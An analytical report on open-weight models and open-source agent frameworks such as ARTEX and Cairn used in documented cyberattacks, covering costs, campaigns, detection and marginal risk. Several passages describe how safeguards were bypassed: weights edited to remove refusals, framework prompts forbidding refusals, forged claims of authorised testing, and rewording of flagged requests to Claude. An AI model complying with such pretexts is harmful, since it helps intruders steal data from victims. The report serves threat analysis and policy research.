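Anyone with a model's weights can remove the refusals its developer trained into it, but testers have seldom needed to. AISI reports that in its July tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but this did little to slow the work. CAISI found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, and K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks in December.

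*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never got past those of safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the government tests of other open models are consistent with this result. The difference reflects how the models were released as much as how much care each company took. Part of Claude's protection comes from separate filters that Anthropic runs around the model, and a developer can't force people who download weights to run such filters.

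A developer who expects users to remove a model's refusals can test the model without them before release. OpenAI did this in August 2025 for gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For security, they trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag puzzles. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It also added little to what other open models could do, except perhaps for a small increase in biology. OpenAI cited these findings in its decision to release the weights.

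Those findings applied to the models and frameworks of mid-2025. CAISI later scored gpt-oss at 49.5% on the Cybench puzzles, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. By 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 was solving more than 80% of the puzzles in Wang and colleagues' bare loop. OpenAI's result is now dated, but its worst-case testing method is still useful. Moonshot's 81% figure describes K3.1 Pro only as released, while a worst-case test would also show what the model could do after a determined attacker had retrained it.

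### What else the developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, close accounts, give logs to investigators, fix a safeguard that users have learned to evade, and withdraw the model. AISI points out that publishing the weights permanently removes these options.

Without logs, misuse is also harder to study. Guru and colleagues could study banned accounts because Anthropic had records of what the users did. No company holds such records for a model running on someone's own server, so public knowledge of AI-assisted hacking probably over-represents closed and hosted models.

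The timing of the Kimi tests shows why the ability to recall a model matters. AISI published its comparison with Mythos 5 on 8 December, 34 days after the weights came out. If a closed model had produced the same result, its developer could have added a filter the same day. Moonshot can publish a safer version of K3.1 Pro, but it can't take back the copies people already have.

### Hosted models can still refuse

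Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, where their requests can still be refused, but hosts differ in how much they filter. Agarwal (2026), of the auditing group Anzen Research, tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, and on another host that ran the official weights without one. The results differed markedly, but the filter may not be the only reason, since the model reasoned before answering on only one of the services.

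Some hosts appear to let nearly everything through. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI used K3.1 Pro as released, through an online service, and that none of its tasks were refused. This is only weak evidence of what an intruder would encounter, because a government tester may be treated differently from an unknown customer.

### What it costs to run a model privately

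Hosted open models are cheap to run. AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. V4-Pro was the cheapest, but it didn't get as far into the network as GLM-5.2. In the December tests, each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

Running K3.1 Pro privately costs far more because the model has about three trillion parameters. Stored compactly, at four bits each, they take up 1.5 terabytes of memory, and the model needs more memory to run. A high-end graphics card for a home computer holds about 32 gigabytes, so the parameters alone would fill 47 of them. A server with eight of the largest data-centre processors, at 288 gigabytes each, has enough memory but costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

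Renting is more realistic. At an assumed $5 an hour per processor, the server would cost $40 an hour, or about $29,000 a month. That would pay for almost 700 successful attacks at AISI's hosted price. Hosts can charge so little because they keep the same machine busy with many customers' requests, while a private user also pays for idle hours.

An intruder with a few targets therefore pays less to use a host than to rent a server, though renting gives more privacy. The company that rents out the server doesn't normally read what passes through the model, but it has a payment record and can switch the machine off. A hospital that wants to keep details of its network in-house faces the same higher cost, unless a smaller model is good enough for its audit.

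Smaller models are the cheapest to run privately, but they lag further behind the best systems. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the organization's 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems within a year. That finding concerns general ability, but if hacking ability follows the same pattern, a home computer could run a model at the level of Mythos 5 by about June 2027.

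## What have attackers done with open agent frameworks?

By December 2026, attackers had used at least five freely downloadable frameworks against real organisations: ARTEX, Cairn, CyberStrikeAI, HexStrike and Hermes Agent. The attackers stole personal and medical data, broke into foreign ministries and gave themselves administrator accounts at a chip company. A campaign often had dozens or hundreds of targets, but investigators have confirmed far fewer break-ins. The two best-documented campaigns account for 19 confirmed break-ins, nine with ARTEX and ten with Cairn.

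### ARTEX in the FBI's notice

Attackers took up ARTEX within weeks of its release. The FBI's notice of 13 November dates the release to July 2026 and the first malicious use to August at the latest. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) puts the release in August, which would make the interval even shorter. ARTEX wasn't especially popular. It collected an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub stars (bookmarks) in its first ten weeks, while CyberStrikeAI eventually had 7,400.

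Some ARTEX intrusions took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. The victims worked in finance, government, defence, energy, healthcare and several other sectors. The FBI finds that ARTEX works well against neglected systems at the edge of an organisation, such as supplier portals, old services and the servers behind mobile apps. A hospital example might be a booking site that nobody has updated since its developer left.

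Attackers seeking money used ARTEX against financial institutions in South Korea and took personal information about roughly 67,000 people. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described the campaign's servers on 7 October, the day before Autumn-27 withdrew the tool. CrowdStrike couldn't identify the attackers.

In another case, attackers reached for victims through their supplier. They compromised customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, which opened a way into more than 2,250 downstream tenants, the separate areas that a shared service keeps for each client. That is how many tenants the attackers could have reached, and they may not have entered all of them or taken anything. The FBI also reports that agents used exposed cloud credentials to alter a system for distributing iPhone apps, which could give attackers a route to everyone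 who installs an app through it.

The notice also reports that protective software on the victim's machines blocked several attempts to move to the computers that manage the network's accounts. The agents listed machines that lacked this software, so it seems to have affected their route through the network even where it didn't stop them.

The FBI attributes the attackers' preference for DeepSeek's Flash family of models to its price, its good balance of capabilities, and its lack of visible guardrails when the user presents the work as penetration testing. Amazon has reported that some intruders stole credentials for AI models and used them to power further attacks at the victim's expense.

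### One operator, more than 200 targets

A group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China ran the largest ARTEX campaign with a detailed public record. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on 29 October, describes the campaign, and Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) summarises the findings. The group targeted more than 200 organisations. Over 11 days from 17 October, a single ARTEX controller, the machine that directs the agents, attacked targets in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, telecoms companies, and American semiconductor and defence organisations.

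CrowdStrike found extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, a probable one at a third, and a compromise of an interior ministry in the Middle East. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *ARTEX*, CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organisations. At at least twelve others, the agents tried common passwords on many accounts or scanned for login details.

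Nine out of more than 200 is less than 4.5%, close to the 5% chance of success in the earlier example of when attacks pay. It isn't a true success rate, because CrowdStrike may have missed some break-ins and the agents may not have seriously attempted to break into every target on the list.

A human operator still ran the campaign, directing a hierarchy of agents, according to *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026). The agents shared their findings, tried another route when blocked and avoided machines with protective software. The campaign relied mainly on DeepSeek and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

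In one intrusion, planning alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens. At the rates AISI paid for its test runs, that would have cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro or $640 with GLM-5.2. The actual cost depends on which version of DeepSeek the attackers used and how much repeated text the host billed at a discount, but a group that breaks into foreign ministries could easily afford either amount.

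Vapor Panda has been active since 2021, long before ARTEX existed. Cornelißen reports that the group probably used ARTEX to gain more footholds in less time, and that its mission hadn't changed. McCarthy and Ramati (2026) note in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* that a second group that investigators associate with the Chinese state, Storm-0940, tried to use ARTEX to reach software companies through their suppliers.

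In November, the cloud-security company Wiz was tracking about a dozen campaigns. Wiz's McCarthy and Ramati call one of these ARTEX-Harvester and connect it, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. The operator tried stolen cloud keys, public sign-up pages, open storage and other routes in parallel across many organisations. Almost every request came through a different home or business internet connection, so blocking an address after an attack did little good. The operator used more than 220 addresses against one target.

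Most of these attempts failed. In one that succeeded, the operator used stolen credentials for a company's code store to get into its cloud account, and copied the secrets and source code stored there. A separate stolen credential gave the operator full control of a cluster of the company's servers.

### HexStrike, CyberStrikeAI and Hermes Agent

In September 2025, the security company Check Point found people on criminal forums discussing how to use HexStrike, one of ARTEX's predecessors, against newly announced flaws in Citrix network devices. Some said they had already succeeded. Those posts are weak evidence of actual break-ins, because forum users have reasons to boast and some were offering to sell access to the devices. McCarthy and Ramati later list HexStrike among the tools seen in real attacks.

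Attackers' use of CyberStrikeAI is better documented. In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal, or a small group, had compromised more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. A firewall controls traffic between a private network and the internet, so taking control of one is a useful first step in an intrusion. The attackers had limited technical ability and used commercial AI models throughout. They relied on weak passwords and exposed management pages, and usually moved on when a network was better protected. Amazon didn't name CyberStrikeAI, but the security company Team Cymru found it running on a server from the campaign. This shows that the attackers had the tool, but not which of the compromises it helped with.

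In later cases, attackers used CyberStrikeAI after they had broken in. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* reconstructs an intrusion into Amazon's cloud service from the service's logs. The attacker used eight identities in four accounts. The agents at one point made 56 requests in 141 milliseconds, but the whole intrusion took 16 days.

In November, the Russian security company Kaspersky described a campaign against educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026) reports that the attackers went from surveying a network to full control of its central account system. Kaspersky drew attention to the implant, the program an intruder leaves on a compromised machine. It was connected to a framework that could choose the next command itself, whereas an ordinary implant waits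 for a person's commands.

Hermes Agent, which isn't a hacking tool, appeared alongside DeepSeek in the summer 2026 case of the Chinese-speaking attacker that Unit 42 examined. Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities* (October 2026) describes the same pairing in the case of a criminal who got around a model's safety controls and used AI to coordinate credential theft, plan telephone fraud and copy databases. The title suggests that the model proposed what to exploit next.

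### BOSSAI: a lone operator whose models refused

Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published on 4 November, describes how one person in Taiwan connected 12 AI agents into a single system, also called BOSSAI. Some of the agents built and maintained the infrastructure, and others looked for weaknesses and attacked. The operator created the system but drew on open-source hacking platforms. It targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities, military systems and gambling sites. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, where medical and other personal data was stolen. The motive is unclear, though Acronis presumes it was money.

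The operator's main difficulty was finding a model that would comply. Commercial models helped set up the servers and software but refused every request to find or exploit a vulnerability. Several would not continue without proof that the work was legal, which the operator did not provide. Chinese open-weight models offered as commercial services also refused, and their replies included lectures on cybercrime law.

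The operator then switched to running "abliterated" models locally, whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. These models complied, but they were weaker, and the operator had little computing power to run them. They produced more data than one person could review, and some of it was wrong. The operator had also told the agents not to interrupt with questions, so when they judged a Honduran military base, a potentially valuable target, to be out of scope, they skipped it without asking.

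Refusals therefore forced this attacker to move from strong models to weak ones, although they didn't prevent the attacks. Laboratory tests of safeguards can easily miss this kind of setback, since government testers have plenty of hardware and can switch to another capable model.

### Cairn: ten of at least 19 organisations

Cairn is an open-source penetration-testing framework built on the usual agent loop. Chinese-speaking attackers used a modified copy of it in August and September 2026, according to Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026). Zorz (2026) reports in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* that they ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and gained access or data at ten. The attackers often typed little more than a web address and a one-line goal. The shortest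 operation took 20 minutes and the longest more than 50 hours, compared with three hours for ARTEX.

Thirteen operations used GLM-5.2, eight used DeepSeek V4 Flash and four used DeepSeek V4 Pro. The attackers seem to have compared the models during the operations, using Pro on targets that Flash had failed to compromise.

None of these models refused, unlike those the BOSSAI operator had tried. Cairn's standard instructions already tell the model not to turn down a task, and the attackers added a false statement that the client had approved the work. Acronis wondered how BOSSAI's models would have reacted to a forged letter of authorisation. The Cairn case suggests that some models accept a claim of approval without evidence, but the models and frameworks differed, so it doesn't show how BOSSAI's models would have reacted.

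The results varied by target:

- At an industry standards body, the attackers obtained dozens of working logins and overwrote a live ballot document. Other flaws let them act as customers and control meetings and votes.
- At an American teachers' union, Cairn's log recorded access to more than a million member records.
- At a semiconductor company, the attackers created new administrator accounts.
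- A sign-up page connected to a defence-policy programme exposed about 500 user records, some with military or government addresses.

People did some of the work. One task against a semiconductor equipment supplier started with the addresses of its remote-access systems and shared passwords for several sites, which somebody had collected earlier. The flaws were mostly familiar types, such as weak passwords and old, published vulnerabilities.

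Cairn's ten out of 19 can't be compared directly with Vapor Panda's nine out of more than 200, because the totals count different things. Cairn's 19 are organisations that it worked on, sometimes for days, while Vapor Panda's total includes some that its agents may barely have touched. The 19 is also a minimum, because the researchers couldn't match every operation to a particular target, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026).

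Other attackers have used Cairn. In October, Arghire (2026) reported in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* that at least three groups or individuals had used it to steal money and keep access to networks. Google has separately reported that Cairn was used against the US aerospace sector. These accounts may overlap with Unit 42's, so adding up their victims could count some of them twice.

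### Lone operators, criminals and state-linked groups

The table groups the main cases by actor. A dash means that the accounts above don't identify the model.

| Tool | Model | Actor | Targets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSSAI | Commercial models for set-up; local models without refusals for attacks | Lone operator in Taiwan | Hundreds of organisations in 11 countries | Breaches at universities and emergency services |
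| CyberStrikeAI, early 2026 | Commercial models | Criminal: one Russian speaker or a small group | FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries | More than 600 firewalls compromised |
| Hermes Agent | DeepSeek | Criminal | Telecoms, among others | Theft of credentials and databases |
| ARTEX, South Korea | – | Criminal, unidentified | Financial institutions | Theft of data on about 67,000 people |
| ARTEX, Vapor Panda | DeepSeek and a second commercial model | State-linked (China) | More than 200 organisations | Nine confirmed compromises |
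| Cairn, August–September | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro | State-linked (China), moderate confidence | At least 19 organisations | Access or data at ten |
| CyberStrikeAI, Kaspersky's case | – | Unidentified | Education in Africa and Latin America | Full control of at least one network |
| ARTEX-Harvester | – | Unidentified | More than a dozen organisations | At least one deep intrusion |
| HexStrike, 2025 | – | Forum users | Citrix network devices | Unconfirmed claims of success |

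The boundaries between the groups are uncertain. CrowdStrike and Unit 42 both use the term "China-nexus", which means a link to China without naming a government agency. Unit 42 has only moderate confidence in its judgement, and thinks one person or a small team ran all 25 operations. A state-linked campaign may therefore involve few more people than a lone criminal's.

Their choice of targets distinguishes them better. Vapor Panda targeted ministries, and the Cairn operators chose semiconductor suppliers, defence-policy bodies and human rights groups, none of which is an obvious source of money. The BOSSAI operator tried almost any target. But criminals can be selective too. ReversingLabs relays a Cisco Talos finding from August that UAT-10147, a Chinese-speaking criminal group, directs AI agents against government, media, technology and gaming organisations for profit.

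The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex intrusions, and ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) describes it as automating hacking even for people with few computer skills. The named cases offer limited support for this. Vapor Panda had five years of experience, and the BOSSAI operator had the skill to build a system of 12 agents. The clearest example of a low-skilled attacker is the one behind the firewall compromises. Some of the unidentified attackers may well be beginners, but investigators have had little chance to assess their ability.

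### How investigators recognise a framework

The best evidence comes from the attacker's own server. Vapor Panda's controller was sometimes open to the internet, and CrowdStrike recovered its tools, target files and the agents' transcripts. McCarthy and Ramati traced an attack using the operator's leaked logs and records from the victim.

Having both sides matters because an agent's log records what the model wrote, not necessarily what happened. ARTEMIS raised false alarms in the university test, and Acronis recorded agents inventing results. The million union records in Cairn's log are plausible, but the union's own logs would be better evidence.

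Investigators who don't have the attacker's server can look for labels left by the tools. ARTEX and similar tools often put words such as "pentest" in the names of the accounts and files they create. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice from 5 December, says that ARTEX traffic may include the word "artex". Some tools also number their tasks. If task numbers are around 4,000 in one victim's logs and around 4,300 in another's the next day, a single installation may have attacked both. McCarthy and Ramati used such a counter, along with other signs, to connect the victims of ARTEX-Harvester.

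A legitimate tester who runs ARTEX leaves the same labels as an attacker, so a label is better evidence of which tool was used than of who used it. Attackers can also change the labels because the code is open, so a missing label does little to rule out ARTEX. The FBI has seen attackers add reassuring words such as "authorized" to their traffic.

Speed is another clue, but it can't separate an AI agent from an ordinary script. The 56 requests in Elastic's case came about 2.5 milliseconds apart on average. No language model writes requests that fast, so conventional code must have sent the batch, perhaps after a model had written or chosen it. Hackers have used scripts like that for decades. The FBI's list includes behaviour that is more distinctive of an agent. An agent quickly rewrites failed requests and tries new credentials as it finds them, while an ordinary script usually repeats the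 steps its author wrote.

In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) find the same mixture in the campaigns they tracked for Unit 42, where agents used standard tools but left distinct traces. In *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, however, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes Amazon executives as saying that attackers can move quickly and blend in even when their tools leave such traces.

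Identifying who was behind an attack is even harder. Analysts have traditionally recognised groups partly by their habits, such as their preferred tools and the order of their steps. When a framework determines both, unrelated groups begin to look alike. McCarthy and Ramati warn against treating all ARTEX activity as one campaign, since it has hundreds of forks and many unconnected users.

The known cases also overrepresent careless attackers. Investigators learned about Vapor Panda's agents partly because the group left its controller open, and they tracked ARTEX-Harvester partly through labels that its operator hadn't removed. An attacker who changes the labels and secures the server may appear in the statistics as an ordinary intruder or not appear at all. The public record could therefore make agents look clumsier than they are and understate how widely attackers use them.

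### Why exposed consoles are not a count of attackers

Researchers can search the internet for ARTEX's web console, the page where an operator sets objectives and follows the agents' progress. The console was open to the internet by default, and many users left it open and kept the original password. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported more than 1,400 exposed copies on 9 November. The FBI's figure for early November is over 1,600, and a longer crawl found 8,427.

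None of these figures is a count of attackers. A console may belong to a company testing its own network, a student trying out the software, or a researcher running a decoy to see who connects. One person can also run several copies. A crawl that lasts for weeks can count an installation again each time it changes address, and it picks up copies that ran for only a day, so a longer crawl gives a bigger total.

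The figures can also be too low, because careful attackers hide their consoles behind firewalls. The FBI thinks the total number of installations is probably much higher than the number researchers can see. The number of victims also varies from console to console. Vapor Panda used a single controller against organisations in at least 14 countries, while many other consoles may never have been used in an attack.

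TechRadar also reports that at least a tenth of the exposed copies, which would be about 140 machines, were running alongside other malicious tools. Those machines are a better starting point for identifying attackers, but the figure isn't a count of criminals, because professional testers also keep hacking software on their machines.

Trends in these counts are a little more informative than the totals. The Hacker News cites the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre's finding that the number of AI agents accessible from the internet had almost doubled since October. If the scans used the same method throughout, the increase probably reflects real growth in use, but it doesn't show how much of that growth came from attackers.

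### Who reports the attacks

Most of what the public knows about these attacks comes from companies that sell protection against them, such as CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Wiz, Google, Elastic, Acronis and Kaspersky. Alarming reports help these companies advertise their products and services. But victims also call them for help, and their software collects the evidence, so hardly anyone else could write these reports.

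The security companies' specific findings deserve more trust than their descriptive language. CrowdStrike reported far fewer confirmed compromises than its headline number of targets, and Acronis devoted much of its summary to the agents' failures. Outside confirmation would still help. Bot Mutiny notes that neither CrowdStrike's report on Vapor Panda nor the press coverage of it cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

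McCarthy and Ramati describe explosive growth. Wiz connected nine incidents in a post about October. Over the next three weeks, twenty more related incidents came to light, and requests for help from Wiz's incident responders tripled. Some of that increase may reflect better recognition, because companies that had read about ARTEX knew what to look for in their logs. Some requests may also have come from companies that were worried but had not been attacked.

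Reports that agree may share the same evidence. The FBI's notice of 13 November relies on outside research for much of its detail, including the console count, so it doesn't independently confirm the companies' figures. Wiz describes Google's threat analysts as internal partners, so their reports may also share evidence. The FBI's December notice is more independent, since it draws on the bureau's own investigations and on reports from victims. It confirms that attackers have used ARTEX and other frameworks against government and law enforcement, but gives no figures for individual campaigns.

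Press summaries can make the picture look more certain than it is. Hackers have breached corporate networks within hours, as *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026), the Axios guide to these free tools, describes. But the FBI's three-hour figure applies only to some intrusions, and Cairn's longest operation took more than two days.

Claims that an attack was the first of its kind need similar care. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports on a system called exploit_agent. The Cairn attackers had already left whole operations to their models in August and September, so whether Google's case was the first depends on how much human preparation a "fully automated" attack can include. The name exploit_agent doesn't match any of the public frameworks, so the case is better evidence about AI agents in general than about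 open ones. The same is true of an earlier case in ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’*, in which attackers used agents to take over a cloud resource and then build and run a mass credential theft, all in under six hours.

Google's reports suggest a rapid change over the autumn. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that in September it saw the more advanced attackers beginning to move from simple prompts to agents. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a growing shift to autonomous multi-agent frameworks.

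Investigators have not linked the November 2026 outages to ARTEX, although they happened during the same weeks as the FBI's notice.

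## How much do these tools add to what attackers could already do?

Researchers use the term "uplift" for what a tool adds to what attackers could already do. For a single attack, it is the chance of success with the tool minus the chance with the best alternative. The 19 confirmed break-ins in the two best-documented ARTEX and Cairn campaigns don't measure uplift, because the attackers might have broken into some of those organisations with older tools.

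### One tool, three baselines

Suppose someone with little training spends a month trying to break into small companies that run an old web application with a known flaw. They could search the web for instructions and use Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made exploits that testers and criminals have relied on for two decades. They could ask an open-weight model for advice in a chat window, without an agent framework. They could give the job to a closed model in a commercial coding agent, until the model's developer notices and closes the account. Or they could download an open agent framework and run it with an open-weight model.

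| What the attacker uses | Chance of success per target | Targets in a month | Expected break-ins | What the open framework adds to the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and Metasploit | 5% | 20 | 1 | 15 points |
| Open model in a chat window | 8% | 25 | 2 | 12 points |
| Closed model in a coding agent | 18% | 50 | 9 | 2 points |
| Open model in an open framework | 20% | 200 | 40 | – |

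The open framework adds 15, 12 or 2 percentage points, depending on what it is compared with. By the definition above, its uplift is 2 points, because the closed agent is the best alternative this attacker has.

The chance of breaking into each target doesn't account for how many targets the attacker can handle. The open framework yields 31 more break-ins than the closed agent, mostly because the example assumes that the closed model's developer closes the account after 50 targets. If the developer never noticed, the closed agent could also try 200 targets and would break into 36. The open framework would then add only four break-ins, so nearly all of its advantage depends on how quickly the developer spots misuse.

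*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) separately estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm from each successful attack. A tool that doubles the number of attempts can double the total harm even if the chance of success stays the same.

According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), "uplift" usually means the change in what people can do when they have access to AI. Most research therefore compares having AI with not having it, so it can't show what publishing a framework or a model's weights adds when attackers can already buy closed agents.

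### Six steps for judging marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) defined the marginal risk of open models as the risk of deliberate misuse they add beyond closed models or existing technology, such as web search. Many earlier studies did not make this comparison. A companion post of the same title on the AI Snake Oil blog presents an MIT study without this comparison as a cautionary tale.

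Kapoor and colleagues adapted threat modelling from computer security into a six-step method, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. They designed it for model weights, but it also works for an open offensive framework.

1. Specify the threat. One example is a low-skilled criminal who downloads a framework to steal data from small organisations with neglected systems. An espionage group that wants more footholds needs a separate analysis.
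2. Establish the existing risk. Without the framework, the criminal could still use Metasploit, buy stolen passwords or misuse a closed coding agent.
3. Establish the existing defences. Prompt updates, stronger logins and separated networks stop much of what the framework attempts. The developers of closed models can also watch for misuse.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk. Showing that ARTEX can break into a server isn't enough, since Metasploit may break into the same one. The evidence has to compare the criminal's results with the framework and without it.
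5. Judge how hard the added risk is to defend against. Familiar defences still work against familiar attacks, but organisations may need them sooner. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a gateway for mobile devices, that attackers exploited within 24 hours of the publication of a working demonstration.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. The main one here is the model inside the framework, because a stronger model can change the answer within months.

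In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues thought open models added little to the existing risk from automated vulnerability detection, where experience with earlier tools offered some evidence. For most other kinds of misuse, they found the research too weak to judge the added risk. They also expected the risk to change as models and defences improved. Open models have since become far better at exploiting real flaws, so the 2024 assessment is weak evidence about the risk from models in late 2026.

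Much of the disagreement about open frameworks concerns steps 2 and 4: what attackers could do already, and whether anyone has measured the difference.

### Old techniques and closed models

In its alert of 30 November, CISA says that agentic offensive frameworks don't change the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. It therefore gives organisations the same advice security teams were hearing years before ARTEX: take systems off the public internet, install updates promptly, adopt logins that resist phishing and divide up their networks.

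Sophos, a security company with more than 625,000 customers, also found in its own investigations that AI helps attackers and defenders do familiar things faster, and that evidence of entirely new kinds of attack is "limited rather than absent". Attackers still have to get in, move between machines and send data out through channels that defenders can watch.

Attackers have also done a great deal with closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations. Guru and colleagues describe how the group connected open-source penetration-testing tools to Claude Code. The agent surveyed the targets' systems, broke in through a public web server, collected credentials and used them to move through the victim's cloud network. It chose its next steps without waiting for instructions,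 while people set the overall direction and controlled the final download of the stolen data. The group did not need open weights or a ready-made offensive framework.

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes someone who probably couldn't have managed without AI, though a state-sponsored group might have. The attacker had copied Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, onto someone else's server. The owner discovered the intrusion, downloaded the attacker's files and gave them to OALABS, a security research group, which recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions.

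The session logs record breaches of at least 14 companies. The attacker often gave instructions as vague as "recon this", and Claude researched the exposed services, wrote the exploit code, checked that it had worked and collected the data. It also drafted reports estimating the data's value, though nothing in the logs confirms that the attacker made any money. The attacker also asked Claude to edit a résumé that included their own full name, which suggests they knew little about staying hidden.

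Safeguards rarely hindered the attacker. Across all the sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one, mostly when the attacker asked how to profit from the stolen data. The attacker got around most of these by rewording the request. Claiming that the work was authorised testing or security research was usually enough. An open model would have added little for this attacker, because the closed models were already doing the work.

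Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports on a Cisco Talos study of AI logs that other hackers had accidentally exposed online. These hackers, at all skill levels, also used mostly closed models to develop attacks and find vulnerabilities. That may partly reflect where Talos looked, since its material included logs from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The study also appeared in August, before most of the known ARTEX campaigns.

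### Speed and reach are uplift too

These tools can lead to attacks that would not otherwise have happened, even when the attacks use only old techniques. CISA says in its alert that techniques haven't changed, but that the frameworks let attackers work faster, target more organisations and try a wider variety of routes. This suggests that the frameworks add little to what attackers can do to one well-studied target, but a lot to how many targets they can reach.

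That reach matters if attackers were short of time rather than targets. Sanabria (2026) argues in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* that they were, citing the 2016 breach of Uber. Two criminals hired a programmer to write a script that tested leaked passwords against private code repositories, which gave them more than 100,000 working logins. They ranked the organisations by website popularity, attacked Uber, and had time to use only one other login before their arrest. Almost all of the organisations on the list escaped because the criminals never got to them, but an agent working unattended could try the rest.

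Recent cases show attacks on that scale. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies over a couple of weeks while a researcher watched. At a few thousand dollars in total, the attacks cost tens of dollars per company. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) describes the theft of data belonging to roughly 200 customers of one software provider, with agents doing nearly all the work. That case is less clear evidence that agents extend attackers' reach, because one successful attack on a supplier can expose hundreds of its customers with or without AI.

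Agents also speed up preparation. In May 2026, Sophos found an attacker using about a dozen agents inside a customer's network to write malware and test it against several security products. The operation produced nearly 80 modules and finished weeks of work in days. The operator later deployed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The techniques weren't new, but a defender who expected weeks between versions would have been unprepared. This attacker also used commercial tools, including the Cursor coding assistant, with Claude Opus 4.5 running at least one of the agents.

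These tools may also let more people carry out attacks, including the people with minimal expertise mentioned in the FBI's warning about ARTEX. Google gave a similar warning in September about attackers with few resources, according to *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026). The breach of 14 companies is better evidence for this than any of the named ARTEX cases, because the logs show how little the attacker contributed. But the attacker used Claude and Codex, so the case supports the claim about agents in general, not about open ones.

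Openness itself may help attackers by letting them use a model without a provider monitoring them. Anthropic could investigate GTG-1002 and disrupt its campaign because the group was using Anthropic's service. It could have done neither if the group had run an open model on its own servers.

Providers don't always catch misuse, though. In the 14-company case, the owner of a hacked server exposed the attacker. The attacker had used a copy of Claude Code stolen from a software developer, and the attacker's files contained other stolen copies. Misuse is harder to spot when it comes from a legitimate customer's installation.

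### Does orchestration matter more than skill?

Guru and colleagues' study of accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 offers another way to look at uplift. Each account has a risk score out of 100 that combines the threat the user posed, the model's capacity to help, and the actual or potential impact.

Like technical skill, the number of techniques an account used was only weakly related to its risk score. GTG-1002 scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another. Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers better than technical skill does.

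If they are right, open frameworks could add a lot to what attackers can do, even when the model is closed. GTG-1002 had to build its own orchestration, the feature that distinguished it as the most dangerous user in Anthropic's records. Anyone who downloads ARTEX gets orchestration ready-made.

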